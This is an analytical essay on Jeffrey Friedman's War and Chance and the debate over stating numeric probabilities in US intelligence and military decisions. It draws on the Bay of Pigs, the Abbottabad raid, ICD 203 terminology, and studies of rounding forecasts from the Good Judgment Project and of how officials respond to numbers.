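# Jeffrey Friedman's War and Chance and the case for precise probabilities in national security

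## How US intelligence words uncertainty, and the argument over numbers

Governments decide on invasions, raids and treaties before anyone can know how they will turn out, so they ask intelligence analysts and military planners how likely different outcomes are. In the United States, analysts and planners usually answer in words such as "likely" or "almost certain", and analysts have argued since the early Cold War about whether to use numbers instead. Jeffrey Friedman (2019), a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argues for numbers in *War and Chance*. He claims that foreign policy officials tend to avoid saying how likely their judgments are to be correct, that they can say it clearly and in percentages, and that decisions suffer when they don't.

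His first example is the Bay of Pigs. Early in 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to assess a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and bring down Fidel Castro. Their report, as reproduced in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*, listed the plan's shortcomings but gave it "a fair chance of ultimate success". David Gray, the brigadier general who wrote the report, told a historian fifteen years later that the Chiefs had put the odds at roughly three in ten. He had meant "fair" as a warning, like a grade of C. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, recalled reading it that way, but David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, thought the plan should have worked. The CIA quoted the phrase in support of the invasion, and Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed it.

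The 30 percent figure rests on the memory of one officer, Gray, who had good reason afterwards to wish the warning had been plainer. The disagreement over the phrase is better documented, because McNamara and Shoup gave their accounts within weeks of the failure.

### The official vocabulary

Sherman Kent, who helped run the CIA's system of national estimates, had met the same problem ten years earlier. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalled a 1951 estimate in which an attack on Yugoslavia was described as "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 percent, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. He wanted a short list of terms with fixed odds. He lost the argument to colleagues he called "poets", who thought such definitions gave language a false precision.

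US intelligence eventually adopted his idea. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies, sets their standards for analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysts who express a likelihood to use one of seven terms or its listed synonym.

| Term | Synonym | Range |
|---|---|---|
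| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Likely" covers a range of 25 percentage points and "roughly even chance" only ten, so an analyst who puts the chance of an event at 57 percent and one who puts it at 78 percent would both write "likely." A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, reports that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. By that account, analysts routinely write "likely" and "unlikely" without thinking of the percentages.

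### What the numbers would measure

The probabilities at issue are subjective: they express a person's degree of belief that a statement is true, from 0 to 100 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, use a standard thought experiment to show that any such belief can be expressed as a number. You choose between two bets for the same prize. You win the first if a certain foreign leader falls by the end of the year, and the second if someone draws a red marble from an urn that holds 30 red and 70 black. If you prefer the urn, you think the leader's chance of falling is at most 30 percent. If the mix of marbles is then adjusted until you no longer care which bet you get, the share of red ones is your probability, which describes your belief about the leader rather than a measured frequency.

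Analytic confidence, as distinct from likelihood, is how sound an analyst thinks the basis for a probability is. In Friedman's example, most people would give a coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads with high confidence. Someone who has not followed an election might also give a candidate a 50 percent chance, simply because they have no idea who will win, and that estimate deserves low confidence. ICD 203 distinguishes the two concepts and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Officials still confuse them. James Clapper, who signed the directive as director of national intelligence, later spoke of the "percentages of confidence" in a debate about likelihood.

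A single forecast is hard to grade. If an analyst gives an event a 30 percent chance and it happens, the analyst may have been wrong or merely unlucky. Over many forecasts two measures help. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove true: of all the statements to which a well-calibrated analyst gives 70 percent, about seven in ten come true. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false:

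Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The score depends on both calibration and how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. If half of a set of events occur, a forecaster who says 50 percent every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, but the forecasts don't show which events are more likely. A forecaster who gives some of those events 80 percent and the rest 20 percent, and is perfectly calibrated on both groups, scores 0.16.

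### The case against

Friedman sorts the skeptics into agnostics, rejectionists and cynics. The agnostics think that probabilities in world politics are too unreliable to be useful. James Mattis, later secretary of defense, wrote in 2008 that it is not "scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome" of a military action. These doubts have serious scholarship behind them. *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, by Friedman and Zeckhauser, draws on the political scientists Robert Jervis and Richard Betts to explain why foreign policy decisions are hard to judge. Jervis studied how one state's action spreads through the reactions of all the others, so that its effects come late, indirectly, and often where nobody expected them. Betts took seriously the charge that strategy is an illusion, but ultimately rejected it. Governments also hide their intentions and lie about them, and no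 two wars are alike enough to yield a frequency. All this makes it hard to see how anyone could arrive at a percentage.

Few people hold this view completely. A milder and more plausible version is that analysts do know something, but only roughly, so vague wording is honest and they should not write as if they could tell a 6-in-10 chance of a coup from a 7-in-10 chance. The Cipher Brief's contributor takes this position and finds even the ICD 203 scale too fine, because it requires analysts to "split hairs" when they can honestly give only a general range.

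The rejectionists go further and hold that stating probabilities does harm. One worry, which Friedman finds in the work of the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal and others, is that numbers create what Friedman calls illusions of rigor. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA military analyst, said in NPR's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* that telling a policymaker there is a 67 percent chance of something makes it sound as though "we really know what's going to happen". He remembered a firm rule at the agency against using numbers for probability.

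They also fear unfair blame. Pollack pointed out that if you wait long enough, the 5 percent event will happen, and he gave the American victory at Midway as an example. An analyst who had put the opposite result at 95 percent might have made a good estimate and would still look foolish. Friedman grants that this fear is more than self-interest, because analysts who unfairly lose their colleagues' trust still become less useful, and analysts who expect such treatment may start to skew their judgments.

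Friedman uses "cynics" to mean officials who gain from vagueness, such as a leader who wants a risky policy to look safe or an adviser who wants to escape deserved blame. They don't make their case in public. He says his impression, after talking with hundreds of practitioners, is that such behavior is uncommon except at the top of government and among pundits.

Reviewing *War and Chance* for *Times Higher Education*, the historian A. W. Purdue (2019) objected that what Donald Rumsfeld called "unknown unknowns" cannot enter a calculation, because nobody can assign a probability to a threat that nobody has imagined. He also suspected that the method would only replace "very likely" with 80 percent, and that a better knowledge of the history of Indochina or Iraq would have done more good. He is right about unimagined threats, and Friedman and Zeckhauser put such cases outside the scope of their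 paper. But the problem affects every estimate, whether in words or numbers. An analyst who calls an invasion "likely" to succeed has overlooked the same things as one who says 70 percent. The objection would apply to numbers in particular only if readers took a number as more complete than a word, which is the rejectionists' claim about illusions of rigor.

### Friedman's answer in principle

Friedman starts from what it means to choose a risky action. Suppose success would bring a gain G and failure a loss L, both compared with doing nothing, and call the chance of success p. The action is worth taking only if

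p × G > (1 − p) × L, that is, if p > L / (G + L).

If failure at the Bay of Pigs would have done as much harm as success would have done good, the plan needed a better than 50 percent chance of success to be worth attempting. Gray's estimate of three in ten was well below that. Anyone who favored the landing had therefore judged, consciously or not, that its chances were high enough.

This is a strong reply to the strict agnostic. If nobody can say anything about how likely a policy is to work, nobody can say that one policy is more likely to work than another, and most argument about foreign policy is pointless. In the book's second chapter, *Subjective Probability and International Politics*, Friedman treats strict agnosticism as a consistent position, but one that no foreign policy analyst could accept. He argues that once analysts admit that their judgments contain any insight at all,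 they can always express it as a percentage.

The reply is weaker against the milder agnostic. A decision to go ahead implies that p lies above a threshold, but not that anyone has a particular p in mind. The marble bets would get a figure from an analyst, but the analyst might give 60 percent on Monday and 70 percent on Tuesday with no new evidence. Friedman tests whether the finer distinctions carry any information using a database of nearly a million forecasts. He also makes a good argument from principle, that the worse people are at judging probabilities, the more reason they have to preserve whatever insight they do have.

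Practitioners raise different objections. Charles Heard (2019), reviewing *War and Chance* in the CIA's journal under a pen name, found its reasoning rigorous but its picture of decision-making close to naive. Officials bargain, carry old commitments and watch domestic politics, and they seldom reopen a whole policy to ask how likely it is to succeed. Friedman can concede nearly all of this, since he says that assessing probabilities is necessary but not sufficient for a sound decision. In a *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review, also titled *War and Chance*, an Air Force major objects that Friedman says little about who should put his standards into effect, or how.

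### Judging a war that has not yet been won

In chapter 6 Friedman argues that leaders sometimes cannot tell whether a policy is making acceptable progress without working out subjective probabilities in detail. The argument draws on his doctoral dissertation, *Cumulative Dynamics and Strategic Assessment* (2013). Most people expect leaders to grow more pessimistic as failures mount, as a gambler should about a slot machine that never pays. Friedman calls playing the slot machine a repeated process. He argues that wars are often cumulative instead, because each year of fighting may wear the enemy down and bring the end closer even though nothing visible has changed. In May 1953, two months before the Korean armistice, the US National Security Council called the search for an acceptable settlement "hopeless" under present conditions.

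An invented example shows how much the difference matters. A strategy has an even chance of being useless. If it works, the enemy will give in during one of the first five years, each equally likely. The chance of victory in the first year is 10 percent. After four years without victory, the chance that the strategy works at all has dropped from 50 percent to about 17 percent. Yet the chance of winning in the next year has risen from 10 percent to about 17 percent, because if the strategy works, the fifth year is the only one left. If a working strategy instead has the same 20 percent chance of success every year, like a slot machine, the first-year chance is again 10 percent, but after four failures the chance for the next year falls to about 6 percent.

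So the same four years of failure can be a reason to stop or a reason to go on for one more year. A general who reports "progress" and a critic who points to the lack of results may both be right about the facts. To settle the matter, they have to state how likely they think the strategy is to work and how soon, and "slow but steady" includes neither. A leader could easily abuse this argument, since one more year may always look like the decisive one. A stated probability at least gives critics something to hold the leader to, since in the example the case for fighting on disappears after year five.

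### Abbottabad

The hunt for Osama bin Laden is the harder test for Friedman's argument, because officials did use numbers. By the spring of 2011, analysts had evidence tying a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, to al Qaeda, and they knew that a tall man lived there and never left. President Obama asked how likely it was that the man was bin Laden. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95 percent, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60. "Red teams", whose job was to attack the evidence, estimated 30 or 40, while other estimates reportedly clustered around 70 or 80. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion".

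Friedman and Zeckhauser think the problem was that the president received several estimates that nobody had combined. If two estimates, 40 percent and 80 percent, seem equally credible, relying on them is like choosing blindly between two urns, one with 40 red marbles in every hundred and one with 80. The chance of drawing red is 60 percent. If the higher estimate seems twice as credible as the lower, the combined estimate is 67 percent. A plain average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent is 69 percent, but the red team was told to be skeptical, so its figure should count for less, which raises the result.

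Averaging of this kind works only when the advisers have seen the same evidence. Suppose two analysts start by thinking a war very unlikely. One learns of secret arms imports and raises his estimate to 30 percent, while the other learns of unannounced air exercises and raises hers to 40. Someone who knew both facts should presumably give a higher estimate than either. This was less of a worry at Abbottabad. Morell said everyone was looking at the same intelligence and the differences came from past experience. His own caution came from the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons.

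An example with invented payoffs shows why the decision needs one number. Suppose a successful raid is worth 100, a raid on the wrong house is worth −150, and doing nothing is worth 0. The raid is then worth ordering if the chance that bin Laden is there exceeds 60 percent. At 69 percent, its expected value is about 22. The expected values for the four separate estimates are −50, 0, 50 and 87.5, which also average about 22, so the president would have the same reason to act if every adviser had said 69 percent. At 50 percent, the expected value is −25 and he should not order the raid. The word "likely" would have been little help, because its official range runs from 55 to 80 percent and the threshold of 60 falls inside it.

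According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, Obama settled on about 50/50 and so gave the most weight to the least credible estimates. *The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, disputes that reading of his remarks and interprets them to mean that he was deciding without knowing whether bin Laden was there. On television a week after the raid, Obama called it "a 55-45 situation", which does little to settle the dispute. Bin Laden turned out to be in the house, but one outcome cannot show whether 50, 69 or 95 percent was the best estimate.

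Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a 69 percent estimate on which everyone agrees is no safer a bet than a 69 percent averaged from conflicting estimates. The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed that most people prefer to bet on known odds, but Friedman and Zeckhauser call this preference a mistake. Someone who would pay extra to bet on red from an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles, instead of one with an unknown mix, seems to believe that red is less than 50 percent likely in the unknown urn. The same person will pay extra when betting on black, yet red and black can't both be less than 50 percent likely. They argue that a president who dreads a failed raid should account for this by assigning a larger loss to failure, without changing the probability.

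Uncertainty about the estimate does matter in deciding whether to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe three situations that all start from a 70 percent chance but differ in what the next month might bring. With the invented payoffs, a raid now is worth 25 in each.

| What analysts may believe in a month | Value of waiting, then choosing | Gain over acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 70 or 80 percent, equally likely | 25 | 0 |
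| 80 percent (75% chance), 50 percent (20%) or 0 (5%) | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| Certain he is there (35% chance), certain he is not (15%), or still 70 percent (50%) | 47.5 | 22.5 |

In the first case nothing the president could learn would change his mind, so he gains nothing by waiting. In the other two he might learn enough to call off the raid. Waiting is also risky, because bin Laden might notice the surveillance and leave. If a month's delay meant a loss of 15 points, only the last case would justify it. Friedman and Zeckhauser call how much an estimate might shift with new information its responsiveness, and they want analysts to report it instead of "low" or "high" confidence. A wide spread of opinion is at best a hint of responsiveness, since advisers who disagree because one of them remembers Iraq will probably still disagree next month.

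Friedman told NPR that he would have put the chance that bin Laden was there at 65 percent when briefing the president. He would have added that individual estimates ranged from 40 to 95 percent, and that there was little prospect of learning more after nine months of surveillance and about forty reviews. The interviewer objected that a president would immediately want to know who was at the low end, and Friedman agreed that the president should ask.

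## What is lost when forecasts are rounded into verbal categories

Friedman gives a figure of 65 percent for Abbottabad, but would 60 or 70 percent have been less accurate? The milder agnostics ask this about all such numbers. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) found a way to test it in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. If fine distinctions are only noise, rounding them away should not make forecasts less accurate.

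Suppose an analyst gives half of her forecasts as 60 percent and the other half as 70 percent. If the difference is noise and both groups come true 65 percent of the time, her Brier score is 0.2300, and changing every forecast to 65 percent improves it to 0.2275. If she is perfectly calibrated, her score is 0.2250, and the same change worsens it to 0.2275. The effect is about 1 percent either way, so it takes a great many forecasts to tell which kind of analyst she is.

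### The forecasts and the method

The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the study, had recruited and studied thousands of volunteers for the project. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a tournament in which five university teams competed to predict world events. The project won every year, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) recount in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. IARPA asked, for example, whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date and who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election. Volunteers entered percentages on a website and could revise them until the question closed.

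Friedman and his coauthors kept only the yes-or-no questions and the people who had made at least 25 forecasts in a year, which left 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions. About half of the forecasts were multiples of 10 percent and another quarter were multiples of 5. The volunteers clearly preferred finer distinctions than seven terms allow, but this doesn't show that they knew enough to make them.

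The researchers scored the original forecasts, moved each one to the midpoint of its bin, and scored them again. Under ICD 203, a forecast of 72 percent falls under "likely", which runs from 55 to 80 percent, and so becomes 67.5 percent. The rounding error is the percentage by which the Brier score worsens. If a group's score on a question goes from 0.160 to 0.200, the rounding error is 25 percent. Forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the researchers averaged the scores within each question and compared questions. This cut their sample from 888,328 forecasts to 380 questions, but it kept them from treating thousands of forecasts about one Russian election as independent evidence.

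They tried four rounding schemes. One used the ICD 203 terms. Another used seven bins of equal width, which match guidelines from the National Intelligence Council, which produces the most authoritative US estimates. A third used three bins, for low, moderate and high confidence. The last used two bins, for phrases such as "we assess", which tell a reader little more than that the analyst thinks a statement is probably true.

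The two coarsest schemes resemble much real intelligence writing. The January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US election included a list of likelihood terms, but its key judgments used "high confidence" and "moderate confidence" instead. Friedman and colleagues treat these phrases as probabilities in their test because they think many analysts use them that way.

| Scheme | Mean loss, all forecasters | Mean loss, superforecasters | Median loss, superforecasters |
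|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 terms | 0.7% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three confidence levels | 11.8% | 236% | 54.7% |
| Two bins | 31.4% | 562% | 141.7% |

The large losses all come from schemes that are coarser than ICD 203 or that space seven bins less well. Forecasters as a whole lost very little under ICD 203. A loss of 0.7 percent would raise their average score from 0.153 to about 0.154, while a loss of 31.4 percent would raise it to 0.201.

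The loss under ICD 203 was small but consistent. In an earlier version of the study, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), Friedman, Baker and colleagues used 764,448 of the forecasts and found that rounding to the ICD 203 terms made scores worse on 72 percent of questions. This would be unlikely if the finer distinctions were all noise.

Other ways of improving forecasts had much larger effects. The project had randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and to receive an hour of training or none. Trained teams averaged 0.136 and untrained individuals 0.189, a difference of 28 percent. An agency that already used the ICD 203 terms faithfully would therefore gain more from training and teamwork than from replacing the terms with numbers.

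### Why the best forecasters lose so much

Some arithmetic helps to explain the three-digit losses. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives an event the probability p. Her expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is the part due to luck. If someone then moves her forecast to q, the expected score becomes

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

so the proportional loss is (q − p)² divided by p(1 − p). At p = 2 percent, the part due to luck is only 0.0196. ICD 203 moves the forecast to 3 percent, which costs about 0.5 percent. Seven equal bins move it to 7.1 percent and cost about 13 percent. Three bins move it to 16.7 and cost 110 percent, and two bins move it to 25 and cost 270 percent.

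Near the middle of the scale, ICD 203 can lose more than three equal bins would. Its bin for "likely" is so wide that a forecast of 57 percent becomes 67.5, a loss of about 4.5 percent. Three equal bins would move the forecast to 50 and lose only 2 percent. ICD 203 still does well overall because its bins are narrow near 0 and 100, where an error of a few points makes the most difference to the score.

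Superforecasters' median score on a question was 0.032, against 0.121 for all forecasters, so the same absolute loss is a much larger percentage for them. The way the study averages its results increases this effect. If a group gives an event a 1 percent chance and it doesn't happen, the group's score is 0.0001. Rounding the forecast into one of two bins raises the score to 0.0625, which is still good, but the rounding error is 62,400 percent. A few questions like this can dominate an average, which is why the median losses in the table are so much smaller than the means. In an extreme case from the 2015 version, superforecasters' mean loss from two bins was more than 80,000 percent on forecasts of 5 percent or less made in the last two weeks before a question closed.

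The medians therefore better show what the best forecasters usually lose. Their median loss of accuracy was 1.7 percent when their forecasts were rounded into the ICD 203 categories. With only two categories, their error scores still more than doubled by the same measure, so a superforecaster who could say only "we assess" would lose most of her advantage on a typical question.

The Brier score also doesn't measure the consequences of a mistake. In the hypothetical raid from the previous section, an attack was worth ordering only if the chance that bin Laden was there exceeded 60 percent. If the estimate is 57 percent, the raid's expected value is −7.5. A president who hears "likely" and takes it to mean 67.5 percent would calculate an expected value of about +19 and order the raid. Friedman and colleagues similarly argue that a few percentage points will not affect most decisions, but nobody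 knows in advance which ones they will affect.

### How many categories the forecasts could support

The researchers also asked how many bins each question could justify. They sorted the forecasts into two equal bins, then three, and so on, until the median loss was no longer statistically detectable. This took an average of 6.1 bins per question. Seven equal bins caused a detectable loss on 42 percent of questions and no detectable loss on the other 58 percent. Friedman and colleagues present the 42 percent as a finding about official guidelines, but it applies better to the National Intelligence Council's equal bins than to ICD 203's bins, which cause less loss.

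The same test also works on one person's forecasts. The average superforecaster could use 11.3 bins. For all volunteers in the 2015 version by Friedman and colleagues, the average was 3.8, fewer than the official seven. Some volunteers had answered only 25 questions, and with so few answers the test would detect only a large loss, so a low count may reflect a short record rather than a lack of skill. The low average is therefore weaker support for the agnostics than it first appears.

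The finding that people who answered more questions could use more probability bins is hard to interpret. Friedman and his coauthors admit that sample size may explain some of this effect, but they argue that the practical lesson is the same because intelligence agencies make vast numbers of judgments. This is only partly convincing, since a larger number of forecasts makes a small loss from rounding easier to detect but doesn't make it larger.

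Skill strongly predicted how many bins a forecaster could use. Forecasters whose Brier scores were one standard deviation better could use about 1.7 more. Those who had an hour of training on topics such as base rates and common biases could use about 0.65 more, and those who worked in teams about 0.5 more. The project assigned training and teamwork at random, so they probably caused these improvements. Numeracy, education and several tests of thinking style had almost no predictive value.

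The analysis had already adjusted for skill, so numeracy could still have mattered by making people more accurate. Mellers and colleagues report that better forecasters did score higher on tests of numeracy and intelligence. But the simple correlations with usable bins in the 2015 version were only 0.08 for numeracy and 0.02 for education, which suggests that numeracy mattered little. Kent's "poets" apparently have no special reason to be excused from giving numbers.

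Forecasters who preferred fine-grained numbers didn't have more usable bins either, once the researchers accounted for skill and practice. This seems to conflict with a passage from Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, quoted by Econlib (2015), which says that people who forecast in single percentage points were more accurate than those who used fives, who were more accurate than those who used tens. Both findings can be true if careful people tend to choose finer numbers, since using finer numbers would not make a careless analyst careful. The same passage describes an earlier test by Mellers in which superforecasters lost accuracy even when she rounded their forecasts to the nearest five points, whereas ordinary forecasters lost little.

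### Easy questions and extreme estimates

The useful precision does not seem to come only from easy questions, such as whether a seemingly secure government will survive the week. The 2015 version breaks the losses down by time. For forecasts made at least 83 days before a question closed, the mean loss for all forecasters was 0.8 percent under ICD 203, 6.2 percent with three bins and 17.4 percent with two. For superforecasters, the losses were 1.3, 61 and 162 percent. The losses with two and three bins are smaller than in the full data but still substantial.

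The researchers sorted the questions into eleven regions and fifteen topics, but neither made much difference to how many bins a question could support. Difficulty seems to have mattered more. In the 2015 version, two rough measures of difficulty, how far the average forecast was from 50 percent and how much forecasts varied, explained about 61 percent of the variation between questions. Fine distinctions were useful in every region and on every kind of topic, but they were more useful where forecasters had good reason to be sure.

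The results for very high and very low estimates were mixed. When the researchers rounded forecasts below about 15 percent or above about 85 percent into seven equal bins, the mean score for all forecasters worsened by 3.4 percent, but the median improved by 0.5 percent. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved the median by 7.5 percent. Rounding made superforecasters less accurate in every part of the scale under both scoring rules.

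Overconfidence probably explains why rounding can make some extreme forecasts more accurate. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, a study of three years of tournament forecasts, found that people were overconfident by only about 3 percent, but that overconfidence was greatest in their most confident forecasts. If events that people call 2 percent likely happen 5 percent of the time, rounding those forecasts to 7 percent brings them slightly closer to the actual rate.

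One of Friedman's stronger claims is that precision helped most with very small probabilities and that forecasters could reliably tell a 5 percent chance from a 2 percent chance. He made this claim to the Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass atrocities, in *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*. Results in the 2015 version of the study weaken it. Both probabilities fall within the lowest ICD 203 bin, and when the researchers moved every forecast in that bin to its midpoint, scores across all forecasters improved by 2 percent on average and by about 4 percent at the median, though neither change was statistically significant. Superforecasters' scores worsened by 27 percent on average but by only 0.4 percent at the median. So there is little sign that most forecasters could tell 2 percent from 5, and even among superforecasters the benefit of precision seems to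 come from a minority of questions.

### From the tournament to an intelligence agency

The size of the losses depends on the assumption that a reader takes each term to mean the midpoint of its range. A reader who knows how analysts use a term could do better. Suppose analysts' estimates average 10 percent when they say something probably won't happen. A reader who knows this will take the phrase to mean 10 percent, not 25, and the loss on a 2 percent forecast falls from 270 percent to 33 percent. When Friedman and colleagues used typical values like this instead of midpoints, the losses shrank for most groups but remained statistically significant. But a reader who ignores the official ranges could lose far more than the study's estimates.

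*Precision of sets of forecasts*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes rounding as a test of precision. It points out that bins of equal width treat 96 percent and 99.99999 percent as nearly the same, although the second is an extraordinary claim. It also notes that rounding can improve a forecast by luck, since moving 75 percent to 77 gives a better score if the event happens. The author prefers to add random noise to forecasts, on a scale that stretches out the extremes, and see how much it takes to reduce accuracy. A commenter replied that this method loses some of its advantages with the Brier score, and the author grants that lucky improvements cancel out in larger samples. The criticism therefore weakens the bin counts for individual volunteers more than the averages across 380 questions.

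The tournament's questions also differed from those in intelligence work. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before a question closed. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026), which reuses the project's data, gives a range of 1 to 549 days. Even so, the data cannot show whether anyone can usefully tell 60 percent from 70 percent when judging how a war will stand in five years. The tournament's questions were also all about the future, while the question about Abbottabad concerned where a man was living at the time. Friedman and colleagues expect fine distinctions to be easier to draw about the present, but they say they have no data to prove it.

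The researchers think professional analysts could match or beat the volunteer forecasters, because analysts train for months and work closely with colleagues. But Mellers and colleagues report that the project's methods produced forecasts 30 percent more accurate than those of professional intelligence analysts, some of whom had classified information. If professionals are less accurate, and skill makes fine distinctions useful, they may lose less from rounding than the volunteers did. A study of Canadian intelligence reports found their forecasts surprisingly well calibrated, which gives more reason for optimism.

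Every volunteer in the tournament gave a percentage, and the researchers rounded it into a verbal category afterwards. They defend this choice by arguing that a forecast of "high confidence" can't be scored without knowing which number the forecaster had in mind, and that analysts must already place a judgment somewhere on the scale to pick the right term. The second argument holds for an analyst who follows ICD 203 carefully, but much less for one who writes "likely" out of habit. Having to give a number may also change the judgment. In Friedman's later work with national security officials, those who had to give numbers made more extreme estimates than those who answered in words.

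## How numbers affect the people who read and write estimates

Two experiments from 2017 test the rejectionists' fear that numbers distort people's judgment. The rounding study could not test this, because every volunteer used percentages and nobody had to act on them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser describe the experiments in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. Their participants were 407 national security officials at two American military colleges and 3,017 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most of the officials were US officers around the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

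### Deciding whether to act

In the first experiment, participants judged three imaginary proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. They were randomly assigned to read the odds in words or in percentages.

In the hostage case, ISIS is holding three American aid workers, whom analysts have traced to a compound in Manbij, Syria. The version with numbers gives a 65 percent chance that the hostages are there and, if they are, an 80 percent chance that Special Forces can rescue them alive. It also gives a 50 percent chance that ISIS will wound or kill American soldiers, a 35 percent chance that the raid will harm civilians, and a 95 percent chance that ISIS will execute the hostages if the raid fails. The other version uses "likely", "very likely", "even chance", "unlikely" and "almost certainly" instead. Both include a warning that the estimates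 are subjective and rest on incomplete information. The researchers also wrote a more optimistic version, with an 80 percent chance that the hostages were at the compound, and a more pessimistic one, with a 50 percent chance.

Participants rated on seven-point scales how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information. Friedman and colleagues found none of the effects that might appear if numbers create illusions of rigor. Reading percentages did not make people quicker to act or less willing to wait, nor did it make them like good plans more and bad plans less. The table shows how much average support for acting changed when the odds were given as numbers.

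| Proposal | 208 War College officials | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hostage rescue | −0.32 | −0.74 |
| Drone strike | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Aid to local forces | +0.09 | −0.26 |
| All three | −0.10 | −0.45 |

All of the changes in the online group were statistically significant, but none of the changes among officials were. The reported p-value of 0.49 for the officials' overall change implies a likely range of about −0.4 to +0.2, so a large rise in their support is improbable, and so is a fall as big as the online group's.

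The other 199 officials, at Air University, read only the hostage case, in the version described above. With numbers instead of words, their support for the raid fell from 5.33 to 4.52 and their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The choice of case explains most of the gap between this result and the much weaker one from the War College. On the same version of the hostage case, the War College officials' support for the raid also fell, by 0.92 points, which was the only significant change among their nine cases.

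In *War and Chance*, Friedman writes that explicit probabilities encourage decision makers to be more cautious when lives and resources are at risk. His chapter on the subject describes experiments with more than six hundred professionals, not just these 407. But the 2017 results support a narrower claim. Numbers did not make officials more eager to act, and they made officials clearly less eager in one kind of hostage rescue, which two groups judged separately. There is no good evidence that numbers changed the officials' views on drone strikes or military aid.

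Support may have fallen because people who read numbers multiplied the probabilities. A 65 percent chance of finding the hostages and an 80 percent chance of then saving them make a 52 percent chance of success, which is much less attractive than "likely" and "very likely" make it sound. Confusion seems an unlikely explanation, since people who read numbers were, if anything, slightly more confident in their decisions.

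The two groups may also have imagined different odds. The researchers translated "unlikely" as 35 percent, but in a review of how people interpret such terms, which they use elsewhere in the paper, the typical reading was 16 percent. Someone who read that civilian casualties were "unlikely" may therefore have pictured less than half the danger that the number conveyed. In the same review, "likely" was read as 69 percent and "very likely" as 85, so the words also made success sound a little more probable. Participants did see a scale showing where each term stood among the seven, which may have helped. If misreading explains the result, that is still a reason to use numbers, since they conveyed what the analysts meant more accurately. But numbers would then make people bolder whenever the words sounded worse than the analysts intended.

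The experiment also cannot show that caution led to better decisions, because the imaginary raid had no outcome. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that acting on incomplete information is sometimes right, and that people might simply dislike basing decisions on numbers. But they argue that officials tend to take too many risks, so some extra caution is probably welcome.

A rejectionist could fairly object that the vignettes warned every participant that the estimates were subjective, while an official who sees "65 percent" on a briefing slide may get no such reminder. The experiment is good evidence that numbers don't create an illusion of rigor when analysts explain where they come from, as Friedman would have done for Obama, but it is weaker evidence about numbers presented without an explanation.

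### Making the estimates

In the second experiment, the War College officials and 1,561 people online made estimates themselves by answering 35 questions. Thirty were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would be dead or out of Syria within six months. About half of the participants answered in percentages, and the others chose from seven terms running from "remote" to "almost certain", each covering a seventh of the scale.

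To compare the two groups, the researchers sorted the percentages into the same seven bins. For each question, they averaged the percentages in each bin and scored everyone in the bin, including those who had used the matching word, as if they had given that average. The officials who used numbers had Brier scores 14 percent worse than those who used words. Among online participants, the gap was 11 percent. The gap among officials shrank to 11 percent when the researchers took the words to mean the midpoint of each bin, 8 percent when they used the ICD 203 ranges and 6 percent when they used the typical readings from the review. It grew to 17 percent with a logarithmic score.

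The officials who used numbers did worse because they gave more extreme answers. Certitude, the distance of an estimate from 50 percent, averaged 26 points among those who used numbers and 19 among those who used words. Suppose an official feels fairly sure of a set of statements, of which 70 percent are true. If she calls them "likely" and this is scored as 65 percent, her expected Brier score is about 0.21. If she has the same knowledge but writes 90 percent, her score worsens to 0.25.

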